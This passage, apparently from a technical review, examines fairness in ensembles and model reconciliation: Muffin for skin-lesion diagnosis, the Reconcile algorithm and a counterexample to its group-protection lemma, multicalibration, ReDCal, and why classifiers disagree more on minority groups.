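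Even these results do not show that a learned head was necessary, because they include no comparison with a plain average of the same networks. Averaging often helps most where networks disagree, which is also where Muffin was meant to help. In *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024), an ensemble designed to be fair to people in several groups at once reduced six measures of unfairness by 41% to 55% on average across 24 tasks. It did about equally well whether it combined its models' outputs by majority vote, average or weighted average.

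Sheng and colleagues tested the choice of training data by training the same head once on the original dataset and once on the weighted images from disadvantaged groups. Training on the weighted images gave lower unfairness on both attributes with about the same accuracy. This supports concentrating on disadvantaged groups, but does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of leaving out the other images.

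### How much could be chance?

Sheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In BiaslessNAS, which uses the same unfairness score, the standard deviation among the five best models of each design was about 0.02. Several of Muffin's improvements are no larger than that, including 0.01 by site for ShuffleNetV2 and DenseNet121, and 0.02 by age for ResNet-18. The comparison is rough because BiaslessNAS scored only two groups, light and dark skin, and Muffin's scores, which add up six or nine groups, may vary more.

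Small groups also raise the unfairness score by chance. If a network is right 80% of the time in every group, its measured accuracy on a group of 25 test images will typically be off by about 6 points, which adds about 0.06 to the score even though the network is perfectly fair. A search over hundreds of combinations can therefore pick one that scored well by luck, and the final test can reveal this only if it uses images that played no part in the search. Sheng and colleagues set aside 16% of the images for validation and 20% for testing, but describe the reward as coming from "the original dataset", so it is unclear whether the search used the test images.

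The paper also does not mention training the head on held-out predictions, the usual precaution in stacking. Without that precaution, the head may have learned too little about how the networks disagree on new patients.

### Overturning correct agreement

Sheng and colleagues expected the head to leave the answer unchanged whenever the base models agreed. The design doesn't enforce this, because the head calculates a new answer for every image. On lesions of the mouth and genitals, Muffin-Site misdiagnosed some images that both of its networks had got right. It was still more accurate than either network in this group, because it kept all the correct answers that only ResNet-50 had given and some of those that only MobileNetV3-Large had given, and these outnumbered the new errors.

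On images of the side of the torso, the head was right whenever at least one network was, which is as well as a perfect chooser could do. This is much easier to achieve in a group with few test images. Because the head can overrule the networks even when they agree, it might also correct some errors they share, but it can also misdiagnose patients whom both networks would have diagnosed correctly.

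### A better score with worse accuracy for dark skin

Sheng and colleagues also tested Muffin on Fitzpatrick17k, with nine classes of skin condition. The combination they chose was more accurate than ResNet-18 on light and medium skin but less accurate on the darkest skin. They counted the result as a success because overall accuracy stayed about the same and the unfairness score improved.

The score permits this because it treats a group above the overall accuracy in the same way as a group below it. The likeliest explanation is that ResNet-18 was more accurate than average on the darkest skin, so a loss there brought the groups closer together. Here is an invented example in which 50% of patients have light skin, 40% medium and 10% dark:

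| | Light | Medium | Dark | Overall accuracy | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 72% | 80% | 71.8% | 0.102 |
| After | 71% | 73% | 71% | 71.8% | 0.028 |

The score falls by almost three quarters, mainly because accuracy drops 9 points for patients with dark skin. This loss doesn't show in overall accuracy, since gains of one point for the other 90% of patients are enough to offset it.

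Philosophers call it *levelling down* when equality comes from making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers cause avoidable harm in this way when they enforce equality between groups by default. The Fitzpatrick17k result is only partly a case of levelling down, because the other two groups gained, but it shows that a fairness score can improve at the expense of a minority group that was not disadvantaged. A patient with dark skin whose disease goes undiagnosed does not benefit from the system now having similar error rates across groups.

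The same effect appears in BiaslessNAS, which designs a single network instead of combining several. Sheng and colleagues ran it once with more weight on accuracy and once with more weight on fairness. With more weight on accuracy, the network was right on 84.4% of images of light skin and 69.2% of images of dark skin. With more weight on fairness, it was right on 79.6% and 71.8%. The gap fell from 15.1 points to 7.8, but about two thirds of the reduction came from lower accuracy on light skin.

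### Later tests and alternatives

The most direct later test of Muffin is less favourable than the original results. *FairSMOE* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used transformers, a more recent kind of image network, on ISIC2019 and CelebA. It compared Muffin with a single network containing a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each image to a few of several small subnetworks. Its version of Muffin joined two networks, which roughly doubled the number of parameters.

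Muffin was less accurate than the basic mixture of experts with all four network designs, by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points on ISIC2019 and 1.1 to 1.5 on CelebA. It did slightly better on *predictive quality disparity*. *Fast and Fair Medical AI on the Edge through Neural Architecture Search* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) defines this measure as the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, so 1 is perfectly fair. On ISIC2019 with the smallest network, the ratio rose from 0.773 to 0.778, while accuracy fell from 74.49% to 72.09%. The ratio rose so little that the worst-served groups probably lost accuracy too. Muffin did slightly worse in every case on a second fairness measure, which compares how often groups receive each prediction.

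*FairSMOE* also proposes its own mixture of experts, which was more accurate than Muffin and did better on both fairness measures throughout. The comparison reports no error bars and does not include a plain average. It may also have put Muffin at a disadvantage by joining two networks of the same size, since the original system searched a pool of varied designs for networks that complemented each other.

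Changing the design of a single network can sometimes help a disadvantaged group as much as combining several networks. In a sample of 100 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, Yang and colleagues found that the conventional network ResNet-50 classified 84 of the light-skin images and 65 of the dark-skin images correctly, while the transformer DeiT-Small classified 85 and 76 correctly. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that more recent large vision-language models are more accurate on average but still perform worse for some groups. Making them larger usually helped less than changing their design or training.

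Some recent work on medical images puts more emphasis on how well models perform for each group than on equality between groups. In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) aim to maximise performance for each group. One of them, Yiyu Shi, also co-authored Muffin. *Fairness without sacrificing accuracy in skin AI* describes SPARE, a method that optimises for each group separately. The paper reports improvements in F1, which combines precision and recall, for both younger and older patients on ISIC2019 and for both light and dark skin on Fitzpatrick17k.

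## Correcting two models where they disagree

Muffin's head can overturn a diagnosis that both networks got right. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proposes an algorithm called Reconcile that instead changes predictions only where two models differ noticeably. It is meant for cases where equally accurate models give the same person very different probabilities. If two models give clearly different average probabilities for the same large set of people, at least one of them must be wrong about that set, and we can find out which by comparing their averages with the actual outcomes.

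### One round of Reconcile

Reconcile applies to two-class tasks. Roth and colleagues count two models as disagreeing about a person if their probabilities differ by more than a tolerance *ε*, whereas the disagreement rate used so far compares predicted classes. With a tolerance of 0.2, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 count as a disagreement even though both models predict "benign", while 0.45 and 0.55 do not, even though the predicted classes differ.

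The algorithm repeats four steps until the models disagree about less than a chosen share *α* of people:

1. Find everyone for whom the two probabilities differ by more than *ε*. Split them into two regions, according to which model's probability is higher.
2. In each region, compare each model's mean prediction with the mean outcome, which is the share of people who turned out to be positive.
3. For each of the four combinations of region and model, multiply the region's share of all people by the squared difference. Choose the combination with the largest result.
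4. Shift that model's predictions throughout that region by the difference.

Suppose two skin-lesion programs, A and B, disagree about 20% of patients:

| Region | Share of patients | Malignant | A's mean prediction | B's mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher | 15% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B higher | 5% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The largest result is 0.15 × 0.2² = 0.006, for program A in the first region, so Reconcile lowers A's predictions there by 0.2. A patient with predictions of 0.8 from A and 0.5 from B now has 0.6 and 0.5. The difference is within the tolerance, so these two predictions will not change again. A patient with 0.9 and 0.3 now has 0.7 and 0.3 and stays in the region for the next round.

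Because the regions depend on both models' predictions, a hospital would have to run both models on every new patient, even if it used only the corrected version of A. The correction also usually changes the type of model. For instance, a logistic regression whose predictions are shifted in one region is no longer a logistic regression.

### Why every shift lowers the Brier score

Let *p* be the model's prediction for someone in the region, *y* the outcome (0 or 1), and Δ the shift. The person's squared error falls by

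(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)² = 2Δ(*y* − *p*) − Δ².

Reconcile sets Δ to the mean of *y* − *p* over the region. Averaging the right-hand side over the region therefore gives 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Nothing changes for anyone else, so

reduction in the Brier score = region's share × Δ².

The shift makes some individuals' predictions worse, but it must lower the average error on the data used to calculate it. If a shift takes a prediction below 0 or above 1, resetting the prediction to that limit lowers the error further.

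A minimum reduction per round follows. While the models disagree about at least a share *α* of people, one of the two regions contains at least *α*/2. The models' mean predictions there differ by more than *ε*, so at least one is more than *ε*/2 away from the mean outcome. Correcting it lowers the Brier score by at least (*α*/2)(*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8. Roth and colleagues round each shift to a grid of fixed values, which costs at most half of this. Their guarantees are:

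- Each round lowers one model's Brier score by at least *αε*²/16, and the other model's score does not change.
- If the original Brier scores are *B*₁ and *B*₂, the algorithm stops after at most 16(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(*αε*²) rounds, because neither score can fall below zero.
- At the end, the models disagree about less than a share *α* of people.

With *ε* = 0.2, *α* = 0.05 and Brier scores of 0.2, the limit is 3,200 rounds.

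These guarantees carry over approximately to new people if neither model was trained on the examples used for the corrections. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(*α*³*ε*²), regardless of how complex the models are. For the same *ε* and *α*, Roth and colleagues' formula requires more than 50 million examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the models will disagree about less than 10% of new people. In practice, evidence that Reconcile works on new data therefore has to come from experiments.

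### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues emphasise that Reconcile guarantees agreement but not correct probabilities. Suppose it rains on half of all days, with no apparent pattern. We cannot tell from weather records whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether each day's weather was fixed in advance, with a true probability of 0 or 1. If two forecasters both said 50% every day, Reconcile would not change their forecasts. It also would not change them if both said 10%, even though it rains on half of all days.

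Reconcile can still correct some errors that two models share. For example, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.35 both mean "benign", but if 60% of the patients with these predictions have a malignant lesion, Reconcile moves both probabilities to 0.6. The perfect chooser's ceiling holds only when the final answer comes from one of the original models, so it does not apply to Reconcile. If the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.2, Reconcile would not correct the error.

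### Tests on five datasets

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five tabular datasets, with tasks that included predicting income, credit decisions and local crime rates. To get pairs of models that disagreed, they trained different types of model on the same data, or the same type on separate sets of people or features. The models were simple, such as decision trees and logistic regression. In each pair, the Brier scores differed by at most 0.05, and the predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. They used a fifth of each dataset for the corrections and another fifth for testing.

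Every run ended in 1 to 7 rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The limits are based on every round making the smallest possible improvement, 0.000125 at these settings. The single shift in the skin-lesion example lowers the Brier score by 48 times that amount.

In nearly all runs, disagreement fell to zero, so no two predictions for the same person differed by more than 0.2. The lowest, median and highest Brier scores also fell on every dataset.

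### Voting, averaging and the order of models

Reconcile takes two models at a time. To combine a larger set, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two models chosen at random, kept one of the results, reconciled it with another model, and continued until they had used every model. They compared this sequential version with other ways of getting a single prediction:

| Alternative | Reconcile's squared error minus the alternative's | 95% confidence interval |
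|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.032 | −0.038 to −0.027 |
| A random model for each person | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| One random model for everyone | −0.012 | −0.019 to −0.005 |
| Average (crime rates only) | +0.130 | +0.126 to +0.135 |

Reconcile had a lower squared error than voting, but this measure puts voting at a disadvantage. A vote outputs only 0 or 1, so every mistake adds the maximum squared error of 1, while Reconcile can output a probability such as 0.6 when the evidence is mixed. Choosing a model at random came closer to Reconcile's error than voting did, which suggests that much of voting's disadvantage comes from discarding the probabilities.

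Behzad and colleagues tested averaging only on crime rates, their only regression task, and it won by a wide margin. They suggest that a shift can push a continuous prediction past the correct value. That can happen to individual predictions, but the shift cannot raise the mean squared error on the data used to calculate it. The dataset has only 1,994 communities, so the corrections may have carried over poorly to new ones.

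The order in which the models are reconciled also affects the final error. On the Adult income dataset, one order gave a squared error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155. That difference is almost as large as Reconcile's average advantage over a random model.

Sequential Reconcile tolerated bad models well. When Behzad and colleagues replaced models in the set with random predictors, two or three replacements severely worsened the majority vote's predictions. Reconcile kept predicting better than the vote until every model had been replaced.

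Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared a newer version directly with averaging on classification tasks. They trained many models of several types for each of four tasks and kept the 25 with the lowest Brier scores. Their algorithm starts with the pairs that differ most. It moves the less accurate model of a pair partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models, and keeps a shift only if it lowers that model's Brier score in the region. Here are the changes relative to averaging the original 25 models:

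| Dataset | Accuracy, reconciled models | Accuracy, best single model | Disagreement after reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +0.28% | +0.37% | −99.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −0.73% | +0.43% | −99.8% |
| Moving house | +0.99% | −0.06% | −90.5% |
| Commuting time | +2.58% | +2.61% | −96.1% |

Reconciling the models almost eliminated their disagreement, even with a strict tolerance of 0.05. This consistency was the main benefit, since choosing the model that was most accurate on validation data gave slightly better accuracy on three of the four datasets.

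### Does Reconcile protect minority groups?

Behzad and colleagues argue that Reconcile also protects minority groups. If one model is accurate for a group and the other is not, they expect the second to become nearly as accurate there as the first. Their lemma covers any group whose share of the population is at least

√(4*ε* + 3*α*).

By the lemma, the second model's final Brier score in that group is at most the first model's original score there plus the same square root.

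In the paper's experiments, *ε* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.05, so the square root is √0.95, or about 0.97. For the lemma to apply, a group would have to make up about 97% of the population, which rules out any minority group. Even then, the lemma would allow the group's Brier score to rise by 0.97, when the maximum score is 1.

With smaller values of *ε* and *α*, the lemma would cover real minorities, but its proof has a gap. The proof first shows that the two final models' overall Brier scores differ by at most 4*ε* + 3*α*. Even if the whole difference fell within the group, their scores there would differ by at most the square root above. This shows only that both models end up about equally accurate for the group. The proof also needs the first model's score *in the group* not to have risen. For this, it relies on the fact that Reconcile lowers that model's *overall* score, which does not guarantee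 this.

A small example shows that the lemma is false. Suppose 20% of people never have the outcome and 80% always do. One model predicts 0.1 for everyone and the other predicts 0.3. If *ε* and *α* are both 0.005, the lemma covers any group containing at least 19% of the population.

The models disagree about everyone, and the mean outcome is 0.8. The first model is further off, so Reconcile raises its predictions by 0.7, to 0.8. The models still disagree, and the second is now the one that is wrong, so Reconcile raises its predictions by 0.5. Both models end at 0.8, apart from tiny rounding differences:

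| | First model | Second model | Average of the two | Both after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for everyone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brier score, overall | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, small group | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, large group | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Under the lemma, the small group's final score could be at most about 0.20, but it is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, both models classified everyone in the small group correctly before Reconcile and incorrectly after it.

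Reconcile worked as it should here. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, 0.8 is the best single prediction for everyone, and the models were right about the small group only by luck. But the lemma as stated does not exclude such cases. Averaging has a stronger guarantee than Reconcile, although Behzad and colleagues contrast the two by saying that averaging does not necessarily protect a minority group. By the squared-error formula, the average's Brier score in any group is never higher than the mean of the two models' scores there, whereas Reconcile's can be.

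The algebra of a single shift shows exactly when a group gains. Take the group's members within the region, and let *δ* be their mean outcome minus their mean prediction, which is the shift that would suit them best. A shift of Δ lowers their mean squared error by

Δ(2*δ* − Δ).

A group's predictions improve only if their best shift is in the same direction as Δ and more than half as large. In the example, the best shift for the first model's predictions on the small group was −0.1, but the correction shifted them by +0.7, which raised their error by 0.63.

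### When disagreement isolates the group

Behzad and colleagues tested their claim by replacing one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group in each dataset with random numbers. They left the other model's predictions unchanged. After the two models were reconciled, the first was almost as accurate for that group as the second.

This test suits Reconcile well because random predictions often differ widely from those of a reasonable model. The group's members are therefore likely to make up much of the disagreement region, and the mean outcome there largely reflects them. The mean would reflect a group less if its members were outnumbered in the region.

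Another example with skin lesions shows how much depends on this. Two programs disagree about 40% of all patients, mostly younger ones:

| | Share of all patients | Malignant | A predicts | B predicts | B after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 36% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Older | 4% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The mean outcome in this region is 0.74, compared with mean predictions of 0.90 for A and 0.56 for B. B's mean is slightly further from the outcome, so Reconcile raises B's predictions by 0.18. This improves its predictions for younger patients but worsens those for older patients, which were already right on average. The programs now disagree only about the older patients. With *α* at 5%, the algorithm stops because they are only 4% of all patients. A still gives them a probability of 0.90, although only 20% have a malignant lesion. With *α* at 1%, another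 round would lower A's prediction for them to 0.20.

Whether the accurate model corrects the inaccurate one can therefore depend on whether the group is larger than *α*. Even if the final models are guaranteed to disagree about less than 5% of people, all of those people could belong to one minority group.

A smaller *α* does not help if each model gives both groups the same probability, as in the 0.1 and 0.3 example. Reconcile corrects predictions using only the two original probabilities, so people with the same pair of probabilities always get the same final predictions. A trained head that receives only the models' outputs has the same limitation.

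### Correcting named groups

The same kind of shift can protect a minority group if it applies to that group directly. A model is *multiaccurate* for a list of groups if its mean prediction is close to the mean outcome in every group on the list. An algorithm can make a model multiaccurate by finding a listed group where the two means differ too much, shifting the predictions for that group's members by the difference, and repeating until no such group is left. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the group's share times the squared shift, for the same reason as in Reconcile.

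In the 0.8 example, naming the small group would lower its predictions to 0 and reduce the overall Brier score by 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128, from 0.16 to 0.032. Also naming the large group would raise its predictions to 1 and reduce the score to 0.

A multiaccurate model can still make errors within a group. Suppose a model gives half of a group a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but 10% of the first half and 90% of the second have the outcome. The mean prediction and the mean outcome are both 0.5, so the model is multiaccurate for this group even though it ranks the two halves the wrong way round.

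*Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring calibration within every listed group (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, 2017). About 90% of the group members who get a prediction of 0.9 must have the outcome, and likewise for every other prediction that enough members get. The groups can overlap, and the list can be very long. For example, it could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as women over 70 with dark skin and a lesion on the back.

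A long list of groups also protects people within a group. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt the members who are likely to repay. If the available data can identify those members, multicalibration can require accurate predictions for them too.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can make any model multicalibrated without increasing its squared error against the true probabilities. The algorithm does not equalise error rates between groups, and they argue that it should not always do so. If a forecaster correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, sunny days in the first city get much worse forecasts than sunny days in the second, but the forecaster has not treated either city unfairly.

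Both methods need more data about groups than Reconcile does. The labelled examples and the data on each new person must record membership of the listed groups, or the attributes that determine it. Without this information about a new person, the model cannot apply the group's shift. Each group must also be large enough to measure its mean outcome. With 25 patients and a 50% chance of the outcome, the standard error of that mean is 10 percentage points. If a calibrated model predicted 0.5 for everyone in the group, shifting its predictions to match the mean of those 25 patients would raise the group's Brier score by 0.01 on average.

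When records of group membership are missing, *proxies* such as a model's guess at each person's group can sometimes replace them. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues show in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) that proxies can provide an upper limit on how far a model is from multiaccuracy or multicalibration for the true groups. Correcting the model for the proxy groups can substantially reduce its errors for the true groups.

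Nobody has to list all the groups in advance. Roth and colleagues propose *contestable models*, which anyone can challenge by naming a group. Each model comes with a set of labelled examples for checking these challenges. If the group is large enough and the model's mean prediction for it is far enough from the mean outcome, the model is corrected. Random noise in the checks keeps the corrections from fitting the quirks of the examples, so the number of challenges one set can handle grows exponentially with the set's size. An organization representing older patients could raise a problem that comparing two models had missed, as long as the checking data include enough older patients.

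### When predictions lead to decisions

A lower Brier score does not always mean better decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show this with a hospital that treats patients whose predicted probability of illness is above one half. With specific numbers, their example looks like this, where each kind of patient makes up half of the population:

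| | First model | Second model | First model after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 0.4 (no treatment) | 0.6 (treatment) | 0.6 (treatment) |
| Ill patients | 0.2 (no treatment) | 0.4 (no treatment) | 0.4 (no treatment) |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wrong decisions | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With a tolerance below 0.2, the models disagree about every patient. The mean outcome is 0.5, which is also the second model's mean prediction, so Reconcile raises the first model's predictions by 0.2. This improves the first model's Brier score, but its predictions now lead to the wrong decision for every patient.

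Du and colleagues' algorithm, ReDCal, finds people for whom the two models recommend different actions and at least one model predicts a clear advantage for the action it recommends. It shifts the worse model's predictions for these people towards the outcomes. It then groups these people by the action this model now recommends and corrects the model's mean prediction in each group. Du and colleagues prove that the Brier scores fall, that the models end up recommending different actions for few people, and that the loss from the decisions rises by at most an amount the user can make as small as desired.

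In the example, the models recommend different actions only for the healthy patients. ReDCal lowers the second model's prediction for them from 0.6 to 0, so both models now correctly recommend no treatment. It does nothing for the ill patients, because both models already recommended not treating them. Both models end up making the wrong decision for the same 50% of patients.

Du and colleagues tested ReDCal on photographs from ImageNet and on the skin lesions in HAM10000, where the decision was whether to treat. Reconcile lowered the Brier score more on both datasets, but ReDCal lowered the loss from the resulting decisions more. Reconcile sometimes raised that loss on new ImageNet images. The experiments measured average loss, so decisions could still have become worse for a group of patients.

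### Errors that the models share

Haghighat and colleagues tried to correct errors that reconciling misses because the models agree. Their *local patching* finds the validation examples most similar to each new person. If a model's predictions for these neighbours are mostly too low or mostly too high, it shifts the model's prediction for the new person in the opposite direction. Local patching alone lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5% to 4.2%. They suspect that five neighbours were too few.

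They report that patching brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. However, they measured closeness by the mean absolute difference between a prediction and those outcomes, which favours predictions near 0 or 1. If 60% of the outcomes are positive, a prediction of 1 has a mean difference of 0.40, while the accurate prediction of 0.6 has 0.48. A plain majority vote scored better on this measure than every version of their method on all four datasets, so the reported improvement is weak evidence that patching removed shared errors.

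Another step, *outlier correction*, changes labels that the average of the 25 models strongly contradicts. This can remove recording errors, but it is risky when the models share a mistake about a minority group. If all 25 models had learned that men are not blond, the algorithm would treat the correct labels of blond men as outliers and flip them in the training data.

### Agreement without reconciling

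Separately trained models can also come to agree without any correction step. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, derive this from the same squared-error formula that describes the gain from averaging. Rearranged for two models, it becomes

mean squared difference = 2 × (first model's error + second model's error − 2 × error of their average).

If averaging two models would barely reduce their error, they must already make similar predictions.

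Eaton and colleagues apply this to stacking with a linear head. Suppose two teams each train their own *k* base models in the same way and stack them. On average, the mean squared difference between the two teams' final predictions is at most four times the reduction in error from stacking 2*k* models instead of *k*. If the error is 0.150 with 20 models and 0.148 with 40, the mean squared difference is at most 0.008, so a typical difference is at most about 0.09. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time, and for neural networks and regression trees trained close to the best possible error for their size.

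None of this requires the models to be accurate. If almost all the base models are useless, adding more changes little, and the two teams will agree on poor predictions.

The limit also applies only to the average over everyone. If a group with 5% of the population accounted for the whole difference of 0.008, the mean squared difference within that group would be 0.16, and the two teams' predictions for its members would typically differ by 0.4.

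## Why models often disagree more on minority-group examples

Two networks that agree on nearly all photographs of blond women may disagree on many photographs of blond men. This might happen for three main reasons. One network may rely more than the other on the spurious pattern that men are not blond. Both may have trained on too few blond men to recognise them reliably. Or the photographs may be hard to judge or wrongly labelled. Higher disagreement in a minority group is not inevitable, and on some of the tasks described earlier, networks disagreed more on the advantaged group.

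### What each cause predicts

Two networks that weight a spurious feature differently will still usually agree on majority examples, because the feature also points to the right answer there. On minority examples it points to the wrong answer, so each network's prediction depends on how heavily it weights the feature, and the two can disagree. More data with the same mix of groups would change little, since the feature would still predict the label just as well. A larger share of minority examples would make it less predictive.

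If models disagree because the training data has too few minority-group examples, more data with the same mix of groups should also help, because some of the new examples will come from the minority group.

More training data may not stop models from disagreeing on hard examples. Suppose half of all lesions with a certain appearance are malignant. With enough data, both models will assign these lesions a probability of malignancy close to 0.5, but one may assign 0.51 and the other 0.49, so their predicted classes will still differ. Only extra information about the patient would help.

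Wrong labels in the training data make what each model learns less reliable, so cleaning the labels should reduce disagreement. A wrong label on a new example cannot affect disagreement, because the models don't use that label to make their predictions. It does affect the measured error, because if both models classify the example correctly, both are counted as wrong.

| Cause | More data, same mix | Larger share of minority examples | Cleaner training labels |
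|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights on a spurious feature | Little change | Less disagreement | Little change |
| Too few examples | Less disagreement | Less disagreement | Some reduction |
| Hard examples | Probabilities converge, but classes may still differ | Same as for more data | Little change |
| Wrong training labels | Some reduction | Some reduction | Less disagreement |

### How much more data can help

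In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model on many random samples of the same size, and call the most common prediction for an example its *main prediction*.

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available information.
- *Bias* is the error from main predictions that differ from those of the best possible classifier.
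- *Variance* is the error from individual models that depart from the main prediction.

Disagreement reflects variance. If a share *v* of models depart from the main prediction (the most common one) on a two-class example, two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), which is 18% when *v* is 10%. Variance raises the error where the main prediction is the best one, but lowers it where the main prediction is wrong, because the models that depart from it are right.

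More training examples reduce variance and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only measuring something new about each person reduces noise.

To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues fit each group's error with a curve of the form

error = *δ* + *αn*^(−*β*),

where *n* is the number of training examples from the group and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose *δ* is 5%, *α* is 1 and *β* is ½ for two groups. With 100 examples from one and 10,000 from the other, the errors are 15% and 6%. Ten times as much data from both would lower them to 8.2% and 5.3%, shrinking the gap from 9 points to 2.8 even though the mix stays the same.

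On census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data, this gap would still be about 4 points and the gap in false positives about 8 points. One estimate of the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Men are the majority in this dataset, so the harder examples do not always belong to the minority.

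Group size was also a poor guide to accuracy when Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted deaths in intensive care. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 71%. Difficulty can raise disagreement even when no group is rare. CIFAR100 has the same number of training images in every class, yet two of Ko and colleagues' networks disagreed about five times as often in the worst classes as in the best.

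With spurious features, the first two causes are hard to separate. LaBonte and colleagues compared ordinary class-balanced training with and without some extra data. On Waterbirds, 600 extra images raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 81.9%. Half of the extra waterbirds were on land, which more than doubled the number of such images. On CelebA, about 10,000 extra faces with the usual mix of groups raised worst-group accuracy only from 66.3% to 67.2%. These results suggest that the mix may matter more than the amount of data. However, the extra faces enlarged the CelebA training set by only 6%, and the Waterbirds gain could also come from having more examples of the rare groups.

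Networks may use the spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions. *FairDropout* (2025) shows a large gap between training and test accuracy for blond men, the minority group in CelebA. A network that relied only on sex would get them wrong in training too, so the gap suggests that it memorised many of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks often classified every minority training example correctly but did poorly on new ones. Disagreement therefore has to be measured on examples that neither network trained on, as with stacking.

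### The disagreement theorem

LaBonte and colleagues prove that different weights on a spurious feature cause more disagreement on minority examples. Let *C* be the value of the *core* feature, such as the shape of the bird, and *S* the value of the spurious feature, such as the background. Each model computes the score

*f* = *αC* + *βS* + *J*,

where *J* is the sum of all other features. The probability of class +1 is (1 + *bf*)/2, where *b* is a positive constant small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

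- Both models compute the same features and differ only in the weights *α* and *β*.
- The sum *α* + *β* is the same for both models.
- The label is always the sign of *C*, so there are no wrong labels.
- *S* has the same sign as the label on majority examples and the opposite sign on minority examples.

The theorem compares a majority and a minority example that have the same label, the same *C* and *J*, and equally large values of *S* with opposite signs. The two models' probabilities for an example differ by

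(*b*/2) × |(*α*₁ − *α*₂)*C* + (*β*₁ − *β*₂)*S*|.

Since the weights have the same sum, *α*₁ − *α*₂ = −(*β*₁ − *β*₂), and this becomes

(*b*/2) × |*β*₁ − *β*₂| × |*C* − *S*|.

(The published proof has a minus sign instead of the plus in the first expression, but its result is correct.)

On the minority example, *C* and *S* have opposite signs, so |*C* − *S*| is the sum of their sizes. On the majority example, it is only the difference between their sizes. The sum exceeds the difference by twice the smaller size, so

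minority difference − majority difference = *b* × |*β*₁ − *β*₂| × min(|*C*|, |*S*|).

This is positive whenever the weights differ and neither feature is zero. It does not matter which model relies more on the spurious feature.

Suppose the true label is +1, *J* is zero, and the two models have core and spurious weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6):

| Example | Score with weights (0.7, 0.3) | Score with weights (0.4, 0.6) |
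|---|---|---|
| Majority: both features are +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Minority: core +1, spurious −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The models agree on the majority example, but only the first is right on the minority one. With *b* = 1, their probabilities for the minority example are 0.7 and 0.4, and the difference of 0.3 matches the formula. If both models had the weights (0.4, 0.6), they would both score −0.2 on the minority example, so they would agree but be wrong.

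### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem is about probabilities, but the disagreement rate is computed from predicted classes. Models with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) give the minority example scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so their probabilities differ, but both predict the right class. When the core and spurious features are equally strong and are the only features, two models predict different classes only if one gives more weight to the core feature than to the spurious one and the other does the reverse.

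The assumption of equal total weight also matters. Suppose one model has weights of (0.7, 0.3) and the other has double those. Their scores are 1.0 and 2.0 on the majority example, but 0.4 and 0.8 on the minority one, so their probabilities now differ more on the *majority* example. In general, the difference is larger on the minority example exactly when one model has a higher core weight and a lower spurious weight than the other. LaBonte and colleagues justify the assumption by observing that stopping training early hardly changes average accuracy. This is weak support, because doubling all of a model's weights would not change its accuracy either.

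Models can also rely on the same spurious feature. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, networks relied almost entirely on simple spurious features, such as background brightness or the visibility of a watermark. In one case, accuracy was nearly perfect in the majority groups and almost zero in the minority groups. On a two-class task, two such networks would rarely disagree on the minority groups, as in the invented group C, because both would almost always give the same wrong answer.

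### Choosing examples by disagreement

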